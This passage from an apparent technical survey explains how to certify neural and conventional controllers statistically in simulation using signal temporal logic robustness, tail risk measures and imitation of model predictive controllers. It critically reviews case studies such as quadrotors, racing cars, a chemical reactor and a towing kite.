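The largest of N sampled losses is an upper bound on this value with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, by the argument for the largest sampled score in any random test. The largest loss is minus the smallest robustness, so if r_min is the lowest robustness in the test, the theorem becomes

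with confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N: Pr[ R ≥ r_min ] ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose the quadrotor flies 1,375 random scenarios and the lowest robustness is 0.04. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, at least 99% of new flights will have robustness of at least 0.04. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller of its two margins, so these flights stay at least 0.54 m from the pole and come within 0.26 m of the goal by the deadline.

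The probability and confidence are the same as for a test with no failures, but STL adds the 4 cm margin. If a real flight stays within 4 cm of the simulated flight for the same scenario, it also meets the specification. Lindemann and colleagues give this as the reason to measure robustness, because they trace many failures to systems that could not tolerate modelling errors or a shift in the data.

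A negative r_min still certifies a looser specification. With r_min = −0.07, at least 99% of flights stay at least 0.43 m from the pole and come within 0.37 m of the goal, which may be acceptable depending on the pole.

The theorem treats the controller as a black box, so it applies to a neural network, an optimiser or a hand-written rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem for STL and applies it to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's specification shows that STL can express more than avoiding obstacles and reaching goals. If a robot and a moving obstacle are on course to come within 0.4 m of each other in the next second, the robot must evade in a prescribed way, and any other evasion violates the specification even if nothing collides.

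*pacSTL* (2025) uses samples to estimate the set of states the system can reach at each moment, then computes the lowest and highest robustness of each predicate over that set. It combines these intervals through the formula to get a robustness range for the whole specification. The guarantee is conservative because it allows for the worst state in each set, even if no single rollout passes through all of them. Scoring whole rollouts avoids this conservatism, but requires new rollouts for each new formula unless the engineer has kept the trajectories.

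### How much of the operating region can be bad

Akella and colleagues uniformly draw the starting state x₀ and the controller's parameters θ, such as the position of the goal. The violation probability is therefore the average, over all pairs (x₀, θ), of the probability w(x₀, θ) that a run from x₀ with parameters θ has negative robustness. If r_min ≥ 0, this average is at most ε with the stated confidence, so ε also bounds the volume of bad starts, weighted by w, as a fraction of the whole set.

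If nothing else is random, each pair (x₀, θ) either always fails or never does, so w is 0 or 1. The average is then the fraction of the set's volume that leads to failure. A certificate with ε = 1% means that at most 1% of the combinations of starting state and parameters, by volume, lead to failure.

With gusts or sensor noise, the average of w may not equal the fraction of the set from which the drone can fail. If the drone fails in one run out of a hundred from every starting state, the average of w is 1%, but that fraction is 100%. Akella and colleagues therefore state the volume result only for the deterministic case and use a weighted volume otherwise.

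Volume is also a poor guide in many dimensions. If the twelve-dimensional ellipsoid of starting states that Curcio and colleagues use is shrunk about its centre to 68% of its width in every direction, the smaller ellipsoid has only 1% of the original volume, because 0.68¹² is about 0.01. A policy could fail from every state in this smaller ellipsoid, including those near hover, and still hold a 1% certificate. That is unlikely for a trained drone policy, since starts near hover are usually the easy ones. But a uniform test puts about 99% of its flights in the outer third of the region, so a 99% guarantee is much weaker evidence about gentle starts than it appears. An engineer who cares about gentle starts has to sample them separately and issue a second certificate.

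### Checks on known distributions and simulated robots

Akella and colleagues tested the theorem on a uniform, a normal and a chi-squared distribution at four risk levels from 1% to 0.1%, with 30 trials of 5,000 samples for each combination. They compared the bounds with quantiles estimated from 50,000 samples, and none of the 360 bounds fell short.

This is weaker support than it sounds. At the 0.1% level, a trial of 5,000 samples has a 0.7% chance of producing a false bound, so there is about a 55% chance that none of the 90 trials at that level would produce one. At the other three levels, the chance per trial is below one in a million. The theorem has a short proof and hardly needs the experiment, which is more useful for showing how loose the bound is. At ε = 1%, the lowest of the 30 bounds for the uniform distribution, which has a maximum of 1, was only 0.019 above the true quantile.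 For the chi-squared distribution, which has a long tail, it was 4.56 above a quantile of about 9.2. The worst sampled robustness will likewise be a tight bound if the worst flights are all slightly bad, but not if a few crash far from where they should be.

The second test used a simulation of the Robotarium, a remotely accessible multi-robot test bed. Three wheeled robots drove to random goals for 30 seconds. The specification required them to stay at least 0.15 m apart at all times and to come within 0.1 m of their goals at some point. A conventional control law, not a neural network, steered each robot towards its goal, and a filter adjusted the commands to prevent collisions. The test therefore supports the theorem for black boxes in general, and the case for neural networks rests on the proof, which doesn't depend on what is inside the black box.

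With ε = 2.75% and δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem requires 496 runs. The experiment used 500 and gave a lower bound of 0.0103, a margin of about 1 cm. In 20,000 fresh runs, 0.13% scored below the bound, compared with the permitted 2.75%. Over 50 repeats of the whole procedure, this fraction never exceeded 1.14%. Using six robots instead of three raises the dimension of the random starting states and goals from 15 to 30, but 500 runs per test were again sufficient in all 50 repeats, with a maximum of 1.46%.

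The lowest of the 50 bounds for three robots was −2.26. The theorem held in that repeat, but a guarantee that most runs score above −2.26 is useless, since that score means a robot was more than 2 m from its goal. If 0.13% of runs score below 0.0103, a test of 500 runs has about a 48% chance of including at least one of them, so the first bound was partly luck. With 1,000 runs, the engineer could discard the six worst at the same ε and δ, and on average only one or two runs would score below 0.0103.

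The robustness formula printed in the paper also mistakenly takes the minimum over time for reaching the goal and the maximum for separation, the reverse of what the text describes. As written, it would require the robots to be at their goals for the whole run and apart at just one moment or more.

### Pass rates, value-at-risk and tail averages

Suppose three drones each score at least 0.20 in 99% of flights. In the remaining 1%, drone A scores between 0 and 0.20, drone B misses the specification by 2 cm, and drone C ends up 1.5 m inside a wall. This example extends one with two systems that the survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses to argue for looking at the tail of the distribution.

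Value-at-risk at the 1% level is the same for all three, because it marks the edge of the worst 1% and does not depend on what lies beyond it. The pass rate separates A, which never fails, from B and C, which both fail in 1% of flights. Only a measure that depends on the size of the failures separates B from C. The usual choice is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of runs. The average robustness over the worst 1% of flights is −0.02 for B and −1.5 for C.

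In the survey's case study of two neural lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, the better controller depended on the measure. One controller had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, which indicates how far the system is from leaving a safe set. Each drove 1,000 runs through a left turn with random starting positions and noisy inputs. The specification required the car to stay within 2.25 of its planned line. The imitation controller met it in 97.5% of runs and the barrier controller in 86.3%, but the barrier controller had better average robustness, with a lower bound of 0.375 against 0.248. The imitation controller did better on value-at-risk for the worst 5% of runs, with bounds on the overshoot of 0.462 against 1.125, and on the average over the worst 15%, with bounds of 1.436 against 1.818. The survey attributes the difference to the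 barrier controller's poor behaviour early in the turn, before it settles.

Ranking the two by mean robustness would have favored the one that left its lane over five times as often. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) choose not to train policies on expected robustness because a few trajectories can give a policy a high average even if it frequently violates the specification.

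Both controllers had the same pass rate on a requirement about steering back towards the line after a large error, but their values-at-risk differed. In all but the worst 5% of runs, the barrier controller had a guaranteed margin of 0.32 and the imitation controller had one of 0.13.

The information about the tail has a price, as the table shows for the worst 1% of runs and δ = 1%.

| Quantity | What it shows | What the bound needs | Rollouts |
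|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | How often the specification fails | A pass or a fail for each run | 459, all passing |
| Value-at-risk | The margin that all but 1% of runs keep | A score for each run | 459 |
| CVaR | The average score in the worst 1% | A score for each run and a known worst possible score | 4,603, for the bound described below |

No finite sample can bound a tail average without a limit on how bad a run can be. One flight in a million with an enormous loss can dominate the average, and a test of a few thousand flights will almost certainly miss it. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, therefore assume a known worst value ℓ for the loss. By the value-at-risk theorem, at most a fraction ε of runs has a loss above the sampled maximum M. In the worst case all of these runs lose ℓ, and the rest of the tail loses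 M, so for ε below α

CVaR_α ≤ M + (ε/α)(ℓ − M)

The figure of 4,603 rollouts is for ε/α = 0.1. Suppose all of these flights pass, the lowest robustness among them is 0.05, and the lowest possible robustness is −8. The lower bound on the average robustness of the worst 1% of flights is then −0.755, which is weak given that every test flight passed. Raising this bound to zero would take about 74,000 flights, all with a robustness of at least 0.05.

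Lindemann and colleagues start from the average of the worst sampled runs and add a correction that is also proportional to the range of possible scores. For the worst 1% and δ = 1%, shrinking that correction to a tenth of the range takes about 285,000 rollouts. Where robustness has no natural limits, they suggest clipping it to a fixed interval. They argue that this rarely matters, because a score below the interval already marks a violation. It does matter when comparing B and C, since clipping at −0.02 makes the two drones identical. A narrow interval reduces the number of rollouts needed, but it also removes part of what CVaR was meant to measure.

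Their bound on value-at-risk needs no range for the scores, but it also needs many rollouts at small risk levels. For the worst 1% with δ = 1%, it gives no finite upper bound on the loss with fewer than 26,492 rollouts. It relies on an inequality that covers the entire distribution of scores at once, so the engineer can get bounds at every risk level from one test and choose the level after seeing the results.

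The value-at-risk of a sum can also exceed the sum of the values-at-risk. Suppose two drones each crash in 0.9% of flights, independently. At the 1% level, the value-at-risk of the number of crashes is zero for each drone but one for the pair, because at least one drone crashes in 1.8% of joint flights. The CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs, which helps an engineer build a fleet's certificate from those of its members.

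### Choosing the scale of the predicates

The quadrotor formula used only metres. Curcio and colleagues' limits cover position, speed, tilt and rotation, so a formula for them mixes metres, metres per second, radians and radians per second. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) points out that a robustness computed from such a mixture has no direct physical meaning, because the rules for computing it compare quantities in different units.

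If the drone is 3 m from the origin (limit 4 m), moving at 4.5 m/s (limit 5 m/s) and tilted by 1.2 radians (limit 1.5), its margins are 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The robustness is the smallest margin, 0.3, which comes from the tilt. Measuring the same tilt in degrees makes its margin 17.2, so the robustness becomes 0.5 and comes from the speed.

Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20, so the robustness is 0.10, the margin for speed. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* recommends normalising by known operating bounds in this way, and *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls normalisation essential in practice. Its example is a robot that must be past position 5 with more than 30% battery. At position 6, the unnormalised robustness is 1 whether the battery is at 31% or 100%.

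The choice of range also matters. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a formula that combines vehicle speed and engine revolutions per minute. Dividing by a single range wide enough for both turned a comfortable speed margin of 45 into about 0.02, which looks like a near violation. The paper instead computes a separate effective range for each formula.

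A deadline determines which moments count toward the score, but the score doesn't measure lateness in seconds. The flight that was one second late scored −0.87 m, while a slower drone that was also one second late could have scored −0.1 m. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses a separate measure, time robustness, which is how long a predicate keeps its truth value around a given moment. By this measure, both drones would fall short by about a second.

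Scaling a predicate's margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so the set of failing rollouts and the bound on the violation probability stay the same. However, the value of r_min, the average over the tail and the ranking of two controllers can all change. An engineer who reports any of these three has to fix the scales before the test and state them with ε and δ.

*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) passes every predicate through the same function, tanh, which maps scores to between −1 and 1. Because tanh is increasing, the rollouts stay in the same order, and a value-at-risk bound converts directly between the original and rescaled scores. The lower limit of −1 is also the known worst value that CVaR requires. But tanh compresses scores far from zero. With margins in metres, a 3 m miss gets −0.995 and an 8 m miss gets −1.000, so CVaR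 hardly distinguishes them.

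## Simulation tests of finished policies

After training, an engineer can apply these bounds to any policy that runs in a simulator. The published tests differ in how demanding the specification is, how widely the scenarios vary and how the researchers turn counts into a claim. These choices often matter more to the value of a certificate than ε and δ do.

### Yes-or-no tests on three simulated machines

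Statistical model checking means simulating a system many times and drawing a statistical conclusion about whether it meets a formal specification. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied it to three neural controllers with specifications in STL. Their test determines whether the probability of meeting the specification is above or below a threshold p, rather than computing an upper limit on the violation probability. The procedure picks the side of p on which the observed pass rate falls, then uses the binomial tail to compute how likely such a result would be if the true probability were on the other side. It stops if the computed value is at most δ and otherwise runs more rollouts.

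One of the systems is the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. The deadline was four seconds, and the threshold for meeting it was 90%. If the car met the deadline at least 90% of the time, the probability of two failures in two rollouts would be at most 0.1², or 1%. With δ = 5%, the test needed 2.2 rollouts on average. Zarei and colleagues repeated every test 100 times, and the average number of rollouts ranged from about 2 to 330. The table combines the test results at δ = 1%.

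| System and specification | What varies between rollouts | Probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: reach the top within 4, 7 or 10 s | Starting position and velocity | Below 30%; 30–60%; 60–90% |
| Two-legged robot: walk a distance of 2.4 or 3.0 in 5 s without falling, tilting past 45° or straying sideways | Starting position and velocity of the feet | 88–98%; 80–88% |
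| Magnet held in the air: keep the accumulated position error below 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10 over 5 s | Size of a step in the commanded height | Below 50%; below 50%; 50–70% |

These ranges differ from the text of the paper, which states that the car reaches the top within ten seconds more than 90% of the time. If "true" in the printed answers meant that the probability is above the threshold, the car would succeed more than 90% of the time but not more than 30% of the time, which is impossible. The car's answers make sense only if "true" means that the probability is below the threshold. The robot's answers make sense only if "true" means that it is above the threshold, since a robot that has walked 3.0 has also walked 2.4.

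The stopping rule causes a bigger problem. Zarei and colleagues state that the procedure is right with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the true probability differs from p, but this cannot hold for every value close to p. The engineer doesn't have to specify a margin around p within which either answer is acceptable, which they count as an advantage over older sequential tests. However, the procedure always stops eventually, and it behaves almost identically whether the true probability is slightly above p or slightly below. The error rates in those two cases therefore add up to almost 1, so at least one of them is about 50% or more, whatever δ is.

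If the procedure checks after every rollout, its error rate can exceed δ after only a few rollouts. For example, when p = 90%, δ = 5% and the true probability is barely above 90%, the procedure has a 5.4% chance of stopping with the wrong answer within eight rollouts, and it can continue for many more. In the experiments, 8 of the 100 repeats of one magnet test disagreed with the majority, compared with the 5 that δ allowed. This is weak evidence that the error rate exceeds δ, since a test with a true error rate of 5% would produce at least 8 disagreements about 13% of the time. An engineer who wants to keep adding rollouts can divide δ among the checks, for example by using δ/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th check. These values (δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on) add up to δ.

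### 100,000 flights through three hoops

Thresholds of 60% or 90% are too low for a safety claim. In *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks*, Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024) aimed for much higher thresholds with policies they trained on STL specifications. One policy flies a quadrotor through three hoops in a fixed order. Another lands a quadrotor on a moving platform, and a third steers ten cars to their goals at once while keeping them half a metre apart.

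The test drew 100,000 starting states for each policy, computed the robustness of every rollout and required at least 99,991 of the values to be positive. By the binomial tail, passing this test gives a certificate with ε = 0.02% and δ = 0.5%. The same test would support ε = 0.01% with only 54% confidence, so the weaker level was used.

This ε is fifty times smaller than the one Curcio and colleagues chose for their drone, but the scenarios are far easier. The hoop flights all start level and at rest, within 0.1 of the same point along each axis, with no gusts or sensor errors. Hashemi and colleagues showed how much noise can matter in a separate experiment, where a policy had to visit two regions and avoid a third. A policy trained without noise met the specification in 65.4% of noisy runs, compared with 94.4% for one trained with noise, a difference that a noise-free test of any size would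 not have revealed.

### From one simulator to another

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, studied how much of a bound still holds when the system changes, for example from the simple model used in training to a more detailed one. The loss is again the negative of the robustness, so negative values are good. They bounded the value-at-risk with ε = 10% and δ = 5%.

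One of their systems is an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car that must take a right-angle turn in a hallway without touching the walls. The policy is a neural network that receives 21 distances from a LiDAR, a laser range sensor, and returns a steering command. They trained six of these networks and simulated each one 50,000 times with each of three sensor models. The ideal model returns true distances plus a little noise. In the dropped-ray model, five randomly chosen rays give false readings for the whole run, as happens when a laser beam bounces off a shiny surface. The third model is a generative network trained on readings from a real car to produce realistic LiDAR data.

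All the car runs were simulated. The real readings served only to train the generative sensor model and to check it, by comparing the steering commands that the six policies gave for real and generated readings. The generative model matched the real readings more closely than the other two models did, although one policy's commands for real and generated readings still differed clearly.

With the ideal sensor, all six networks kept a margin of at least 0.04 m in 90% of runs. With either of the other sensor models, none could get a 90% certificate. The network with the best value-at-risk under the ideal sensor had the worst under the generated readings. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the safest policy on the simple model is likely to be the safest on the real system, but their car results do not support this.

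Their theorem connects the two systems through the distance between their trajectories. Run the same scenario on both, and suppose that the two states are never more than Δ apart. The distance from a state to the nearest violation changes by at most as much as the state moves, so at each moment the second system's margin is at most Δ smaller. Taking minimums and maximums over time cannot enlarge that difference, and the same holds for "and", "or" and the other STL operators once the formula has no negations except in front of predicates. For every scenario, therefore,

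ρ(second system) ≥ ρ(first system) − Δ

The loss on the second system is at most Δ higher in every scenario, so the value-at-risk is also at most Δ higher:

VaR(second system) ≤ VaR(first system) + Δ

The same argument applies to CVaR. The difficulty is finding Δ. If the engineer knows how strongly the physics, the sensor and the network can each amplify a small change in their input, a recursion gives Δ at every step, but this value usually grows fast. If errors can grow by 5% per step, after 100 steps the bound is about 2,600 times the largest disturbance in a single step. Δ doesn't grow with time if the closed loop is incrementally input-to-state stable, which means that a bounded disturbance can only push two trajectories a bounded distance apart. But an engineer would have to prove this property for the network in question.

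Cleaveland and colleagues estimated the trajectory distance from pairs of runs. For the car, they compared the dropped-ray model with the generated readings over 5,000 pairs. Their other system is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Its STL specification requires it to return within a set time whenever it leaves a band of distances from the pipe. They compared a simplified, linear model of the vehicle with a detailed physics engine, using 300 pairs of three-minute runs. They trained four policies for the vehicle and labelled them by the safety range used in training. The table gives value-at-risk figures, and its final column adds the value-at-risk of the trajectory distance to that of the first system.

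| Policy | First system | Second system, tested directly | Second system, bound from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, network 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 2.02 |
| Car, network 6 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Underwater vehicle, range 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | 5.2 |
| Underwater vehicle, range 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 28.1 |
| Underwater vehicle, range 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | 7.3 |
| Underwater vehicle, range 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | 5.7 |

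The bounds were never too low, but they were too loose to certify anything. Three of the four underwater policies did well in the physics engine, yet all four bounds are positive. For the car, even the best bound is about 15 times the value found by direct testing. One reason is that the theorem subtracts the whole distance between two trajectories from the safety margin. If one trajectory runs half a metre ahead of the other along the hallway, the car is no closer to a wall, but the bound gets worse by half a metre.

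The bounds in the last column are also weaker than their label. The theorem that Cleaveland and colleagues use here does not cover this case, because adding the two values is valid for CVaR but not for value-at-risk. By a union bound, if at most 10% of scenarios exceed the first value and at most 10% exceed the second, at most 20% exceed the sum. The 0.81 m bound for network 6 therefore holds for 80% of runs, not 90%.

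Adding the largest distance among the sampled pairs as Δ gave looser bounds, such as 2.84 m for network 6. The largest of 5,000 samples may not be the largest possible distance, but by the scenario argument, with 99% confidence, at most 0.1% of scenarios have a larger one. A bound built this way covers 89.9% of runs, with δ increased by 0.01.

The direct results for the underwater vehicle have a similar problem. Cleaveland and colleagues' formula for bounding the value-at-risk adds a correction to the 90% level and uses the loss at the corrected level. With 300 runs the correction is 16 percentage points, which gives a level of 106%, and no such level exists. The formula needs about 890 runs to give a finite bound at these settings, so the underwater figures in the third column are better read as estimates. The order-statistic bound does work with 300 runs, and at the same ε and δ it would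 be the 22nd worst loss.

The sampled version of the method also doesn't save any simulation, because it needs runs of the second system that the engineer could use to test the policy directly. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that on a real machine it may be impossible to reproduce the same random draws in both systems.

### A certificate for excess cost

An engineer may want to certify performance as well as safety limits. Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, bounded how much worse a policy performs than the best possible controller. They trained one transformer, the type of network behind language models, to control many different linear systems. It receives recent states and the weights that define the cost, but no model of the system. The best controller for a linear system with a quadratic cost has an exact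 formula, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), so they could compute the excess cost of every rollout.

Let xᵀPx be the lowest possible cost from state x onward, and let e be the difference between the network's command and the optimal one in that state. In every step,

cost of this step + lowest cost from the next state = lowest cost from this state + eᵀWe

where W is a matrix that converts a wrong command into added cost. Summed over the rollout, the lowest-cost terms cancel except at the two ends. The total cost is then the optimal cost, plus the sum of the terms eᵀWe, minus a remainder that is never negative. Dropping the remainder gives an upper bound. The score X of a rollout is the sum of the terms eᵀWe divided by the optimal cost, so the policy's cost over the rollout is at most 1 + X times the optimum.

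X has no natural threshold between good and bad values, so Bin Mohaya and colleagues set one from data. For each of 28 simulated systems, they ran 200 calibration rollouts and took the largest X as the threshold. Then they ran 1,000 fresh validation rollouts, counted how many exceeded the threshold and applied the Clopper-Pearson limit with δ = 5%. For each 500-step rollout, they drew new physical parameters within 10% of nominal values, one of nine cost settings and a new starting state. For the 13 systems outside the original training set, they tuned a copy of the network to each system before calibration.

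The bounds on the probability of exceeding the threshold were all at most 3.1%, and they stayed under 3.8% after correcting for 28 simultaneous claims. In theory, a new rollout should exceed the largest of 200 earlier ones with probability 1/201, or about 0.5%, and the average over the 28 systems was close to this, at 0.6%.

The threshold comes from the policy's own worst calibration run, so a policy that performs badly gets a higher threshold, as the results for four of the systems show.

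| System | Certified excess cost | Median excess in validation | Worst excess in validation | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle suspension | 0.0005% | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 2.4% |
| DC motor | 5.3% | 0.004% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Segway | 600% | 13% | 1,500% | 0.5% |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,100% | 4.4% | 6,200% | 1.2% |

The Segway policy looks better than the suspension policy if they are compared by ε alone, but its certificate allows a cost seven times the optimum. Setting an acceptable excess in advance, say 10%, and checking which systems meet it would be more useful to a buyer. Twenty of the 28 systems have a certified excess below 10%.

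Splitting the rollouts into calibration and validation sets keeps the proof simple but isn't necessary. With the same δ, the order-statistic bound already certifies the largest of the 200 calibration scores at ε = 1.5%, a better result than validation gives for eight of the systems. Applied to all 1,200 rollouts, the bound would allow the 11th largest score as the threshold at the same ε.

The simulated systems are linear and noise-free, and the network receives the full state. Bin Mohaya and colleagues list noise, model errors and partial observation as future work. The certificate covers only the first 500 steps unless the optimal controller then takes over. That controller needs a model of the system, which the transformer was meant to work without.

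### Where and why a certified policy fails

Each of these tests gives a violation rate, or a bound on a score, for one policy under one distribution. An engineer has to go back to the rollouts to find out which scenarios fail. Zarei and colleagues plotted the mountain car's starting positions and velocities and coloured each point by whether the car made the deadline. This works because the starting state has only two variables. A single plot can't show where the failures are for a quadrotor whose starting state has twelve variables, or for one whose failures depend on a sequence of gusts. Plotting also doesn't help when a test finds no failures.

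Finding out why a policy fails requires a controlled comparison. Cleaveland and colleagues changed only the car's sensor model between tests, so the lost LiDAR rays must account for the jump in collisions. The comparison does not show which rays matter most or how they lead the networks to err.

Some failures may also be unavoidable. In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) developed a method that can separate these from the network's own mistakes. They describe the task as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible actions in each state and the probabilities of what follows. The network chooses the actions, and random simulation measures how often it succeeds. Because the model is explicit, a model checker can also compute the best result that any policy could achieve.

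Their test case is Racetrack, in which a vehicle on a grid has to reach a goal without hitting a wall, and each acceleration command has some chance of having no effect. According to *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, a page by Perspicuous Computing, the project behind the method, they trained the network to reach the goal as often as possible and crash as rarely as possible. Suppose the network crashes in 8% of runs and the best possible policy in 7%. Further training could then remove at most one percentage point, and the engineer would have to change the vehicle or the track to do better. The engineer could not learn this from the violation rate alone. In a longer version of the study, Gros and colleagues also examined how the method scales with the size of the track and the amount of training.

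The method treats the network as a black box, but *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the method requires a formal, executable model of the whole decision problem. A physics engine that only returns the next state, like the one for the underwater vehicle, is enough to certify a violation rate but not to compute the lowest achievable rate.

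## Simulation tests of networks that imitate a model predictive controller

When a network copies an existing controller, the engineer can compare their commands at any state. The original is usually a model predictive controller (MPC), which computes a new plan at every step by solving an optimisation problem. Solving it often takes too long on the available hardware, while a network trained on the solutions needs only a few matrix multiplications.

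An MPC with hard constraints and suitable tuning provably keeps its system within limits and brings it to the target. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* points out that replacing the solver with a network loses these guarantees, unless the engineer designs the approximation to preserve them. The review sorts methods by whether they preserve the guarantees strictly, with some probability, or not at all.

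### An MPC that tolerates small errors

Hertneck and colleagues preserve the guarantees with some probability, through an MPC that tolerates errors in its command up to a fixed size, η.

Their simulated chemical reactor has two state variables and one input, the flow of coolant, and the MPC plans 180 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the applied command is slightly off, the reactor ends up a little away from the state that the plan predicted, and the next plan has to start from there. If the old plan ran right along a limit, there may be no new plan that respects it. The MPC therefore plans with tighter limits than the real ones, and tightens them more for later steps, because errors have had longer to build up:

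limits at step k = (1 − s_k) × real limits, with s_k = s₁ (1 − √ρ^k) / (1 − √ρ)

Here s₁ = 0.0022 is the tightening that one step's error requires, and ρ = 0.9913 describes how fast a feedback law can bring two nearby trajectories back together. The effect of old errors fades, so the tightening levels off. By the end of the 180 steps it has reached about 27%, so the plan must keep a state variable whose actual limits are ±0.2 within ±0.145.

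Their theorem covers any controller whose command stays within η of the MPC's at every step. If the tightened problem has a solution at the starting state, the controller keeps the reactor within its real limits indefinitely and brings it close to the target, where a simple linear controller takes over. They chose η = 0.0051 for a coolant flow between 0 and 2, so the network's command may differ from the MPC's by about a quarter of one percent of the range. An older robust design would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

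In the test, the network's command has to stay within η of the MPC's until the linear controller takes over. This gives a chain of two inequalities:

Pr[ stable and within limits ] ≥ Pr[ error at most η along the whole run ] ≥ observed success rate − Hoeffding margin

The first inequality follows from the theorem and involves no statistics. The second holds with confidence 1 − δ. For the reactor, the final value in the chain of inequalities is 99%.

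This certificate has no time limit, unlike one from fixed-length rollouts, because a separate proof covers everything that happens once the reactor is in the linear controller's region. That proof, like the theorem, assumes an exact model of the reactor.

### What a failed imitation test means

The first inequality works in only one direction, so a run can fail the test and still be safe. A run fails if the error exceeds η at even one state, though an error far from any limit may do no harm. The tolerance η has to cover the worst case, in which every error pushes the reactor the wrong way at every step, and real errors rarely do that. The roughly 45 runs that failed the reactor test may all have been safe. A network that controlled the reactor differently from the predictive controller, and better, would fail every time.

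A failed test means that the argument doesn't apply to this network, and the engineer still doesn't know whether the policy is safe. In Hertneck and colleagues' procedure, the engineer then retrains the network and tests it again, and so has to divide δ among the planned attempts. The engineer could also count the runs that break a limit and directly bound how often this happens. This requires no comparison with the MPC, but the certificate then covers only the length of the runs.

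The comparison also takes a lot of computing time. Solving the MPC took 0.71 seconds per state on average, so labelling the 1.6 million training states would take about 315 hours, and the test requires further MPC solutions at every step of every run. The whole procedure took roughly 500 hours on a four-core PC for a system with two state variables. The finished network computes each command in 3 milliseconds.

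### The same test without the robust MPC

Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) applied this test to an impact wrench in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*. The wrench tightens bolts with a spring-loaded hammer that strikes up to 40 times a second. If the hammer rebounds to the end of its groove, the vibration can harm the operator and wear out the tool. The controller has to set the motor torque 1,000 times a second. On a desktop processor, the MPC took 116 milliseconds on average to compute a command, and the network took 0.24 milliseconds.

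The test used 35,000 simulated trajectories and counted a run as a success if the network's outputs differed from the MPC's by at most 2% of each output's range at every step. The success rate was 97.99%. Subtracting the Hoeffding margin of 0.87 percentage points gives a success probability of at least 97% with 99% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit from the same runs would be about 97.8%.

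This bound only covers imitation. The wrench's MPC has soft constraints, so it can exceed the hammer limit and incur a penalty in its cost function. It also doesn't tighten its limits to allow for a 2% error, and no theorem connects that error to the hammer's position. The first inequality in Hertneck and colleagues' chain is therefore missing, and a run can pass the test even if the hammer hits the end of its groove. Counting the runs in which that happens would have bounded the probability of this failure with almost no extra work.

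The other evidence on the limit is favourable but thin. In a simulation of 40 consecutive impacts, the MPC and the network both respected the limit, while a conventional speed controller broke it repeatedly. On a real wrench, the network ran for about a second. The spring angle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2, which Benazet and colleagues attributed to a probable mismatch between the model and the tool. The hammer stayed within its limit, but it also did so under the conventional controller, because the resistance was moderate.

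### A towing kite that flies close to its limit

Karg and colleagues did not use a tolerance for the network's error. Their system is a kite that tows a boat. The kite pulls hardest when it flies low, but it must never drop below 100 m, so a good controller keeps it close to that height.

Karg and colleagues imitated an MPC that plans 40 steps of 0.15 seconds and accounts for four combinations of extreme values, with a glide ratio of 4 or 6 and a wind speed of 6 or 10 m/s. In the simulations, the glide ratio and wind speed can take any value in between, the wind is turbulent, and a filter has to estimate the kite's state from noisy measurements. The network adds its own approximation error. Karg and colleagues state that bounds on these errors cannot be obtained for a general nonlinear system. Instead, they had the MPC plan to keep the kite some distance above 100 m, trained a network on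 its solutions, and tested whether that distance was enough to keep the kite above 100 m.

Each network has six layers of 30 neurons and was trained on 80,000 examples from 200 simulated flights under the MPC. Karg and colleagues also tried training on states drawn at random from the whole feasible region. On states along the MPC's flights, the networks trained on flights had a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.164 for those trained on random states. On random states, the errors were 0.21 and 0.005, respectively. Checking the commands only at random states would therefore have made the networks trained on random states look better, although they copy the MPC poorly where the kite actually flies.

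They trained four networks, with safety margins of 0, 2, 4 and 6 m, and flew each through the same 1,388 random scenarios of 60 seconds. Each flight's score was 100 m minus its lowest height, so a positive score meant that the flight had dropped below 100 m. With ε = 2% and δ = 10⁻⁶, the order-statistic bound let them discard the three worst flights, so a network passed if its fourth-worst score was at most zero.

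| Safety margin | Flights that stayed above 100 m | Fourth-worst score | Average thrust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 660 of 1,388 | 1.68 m too low | 227.5 kN | No |
| 2 m | 1,380 of 1,388 | 0.27 m too low | 226.0 kN | No |
| 4 m | 1,385 of 1,388 | 0.32 m to spare | 224.2 kN | Yes |
| 6 m | 1,387 of 1,388 | 1.82 m to spare | 222.2 kN | Yes |

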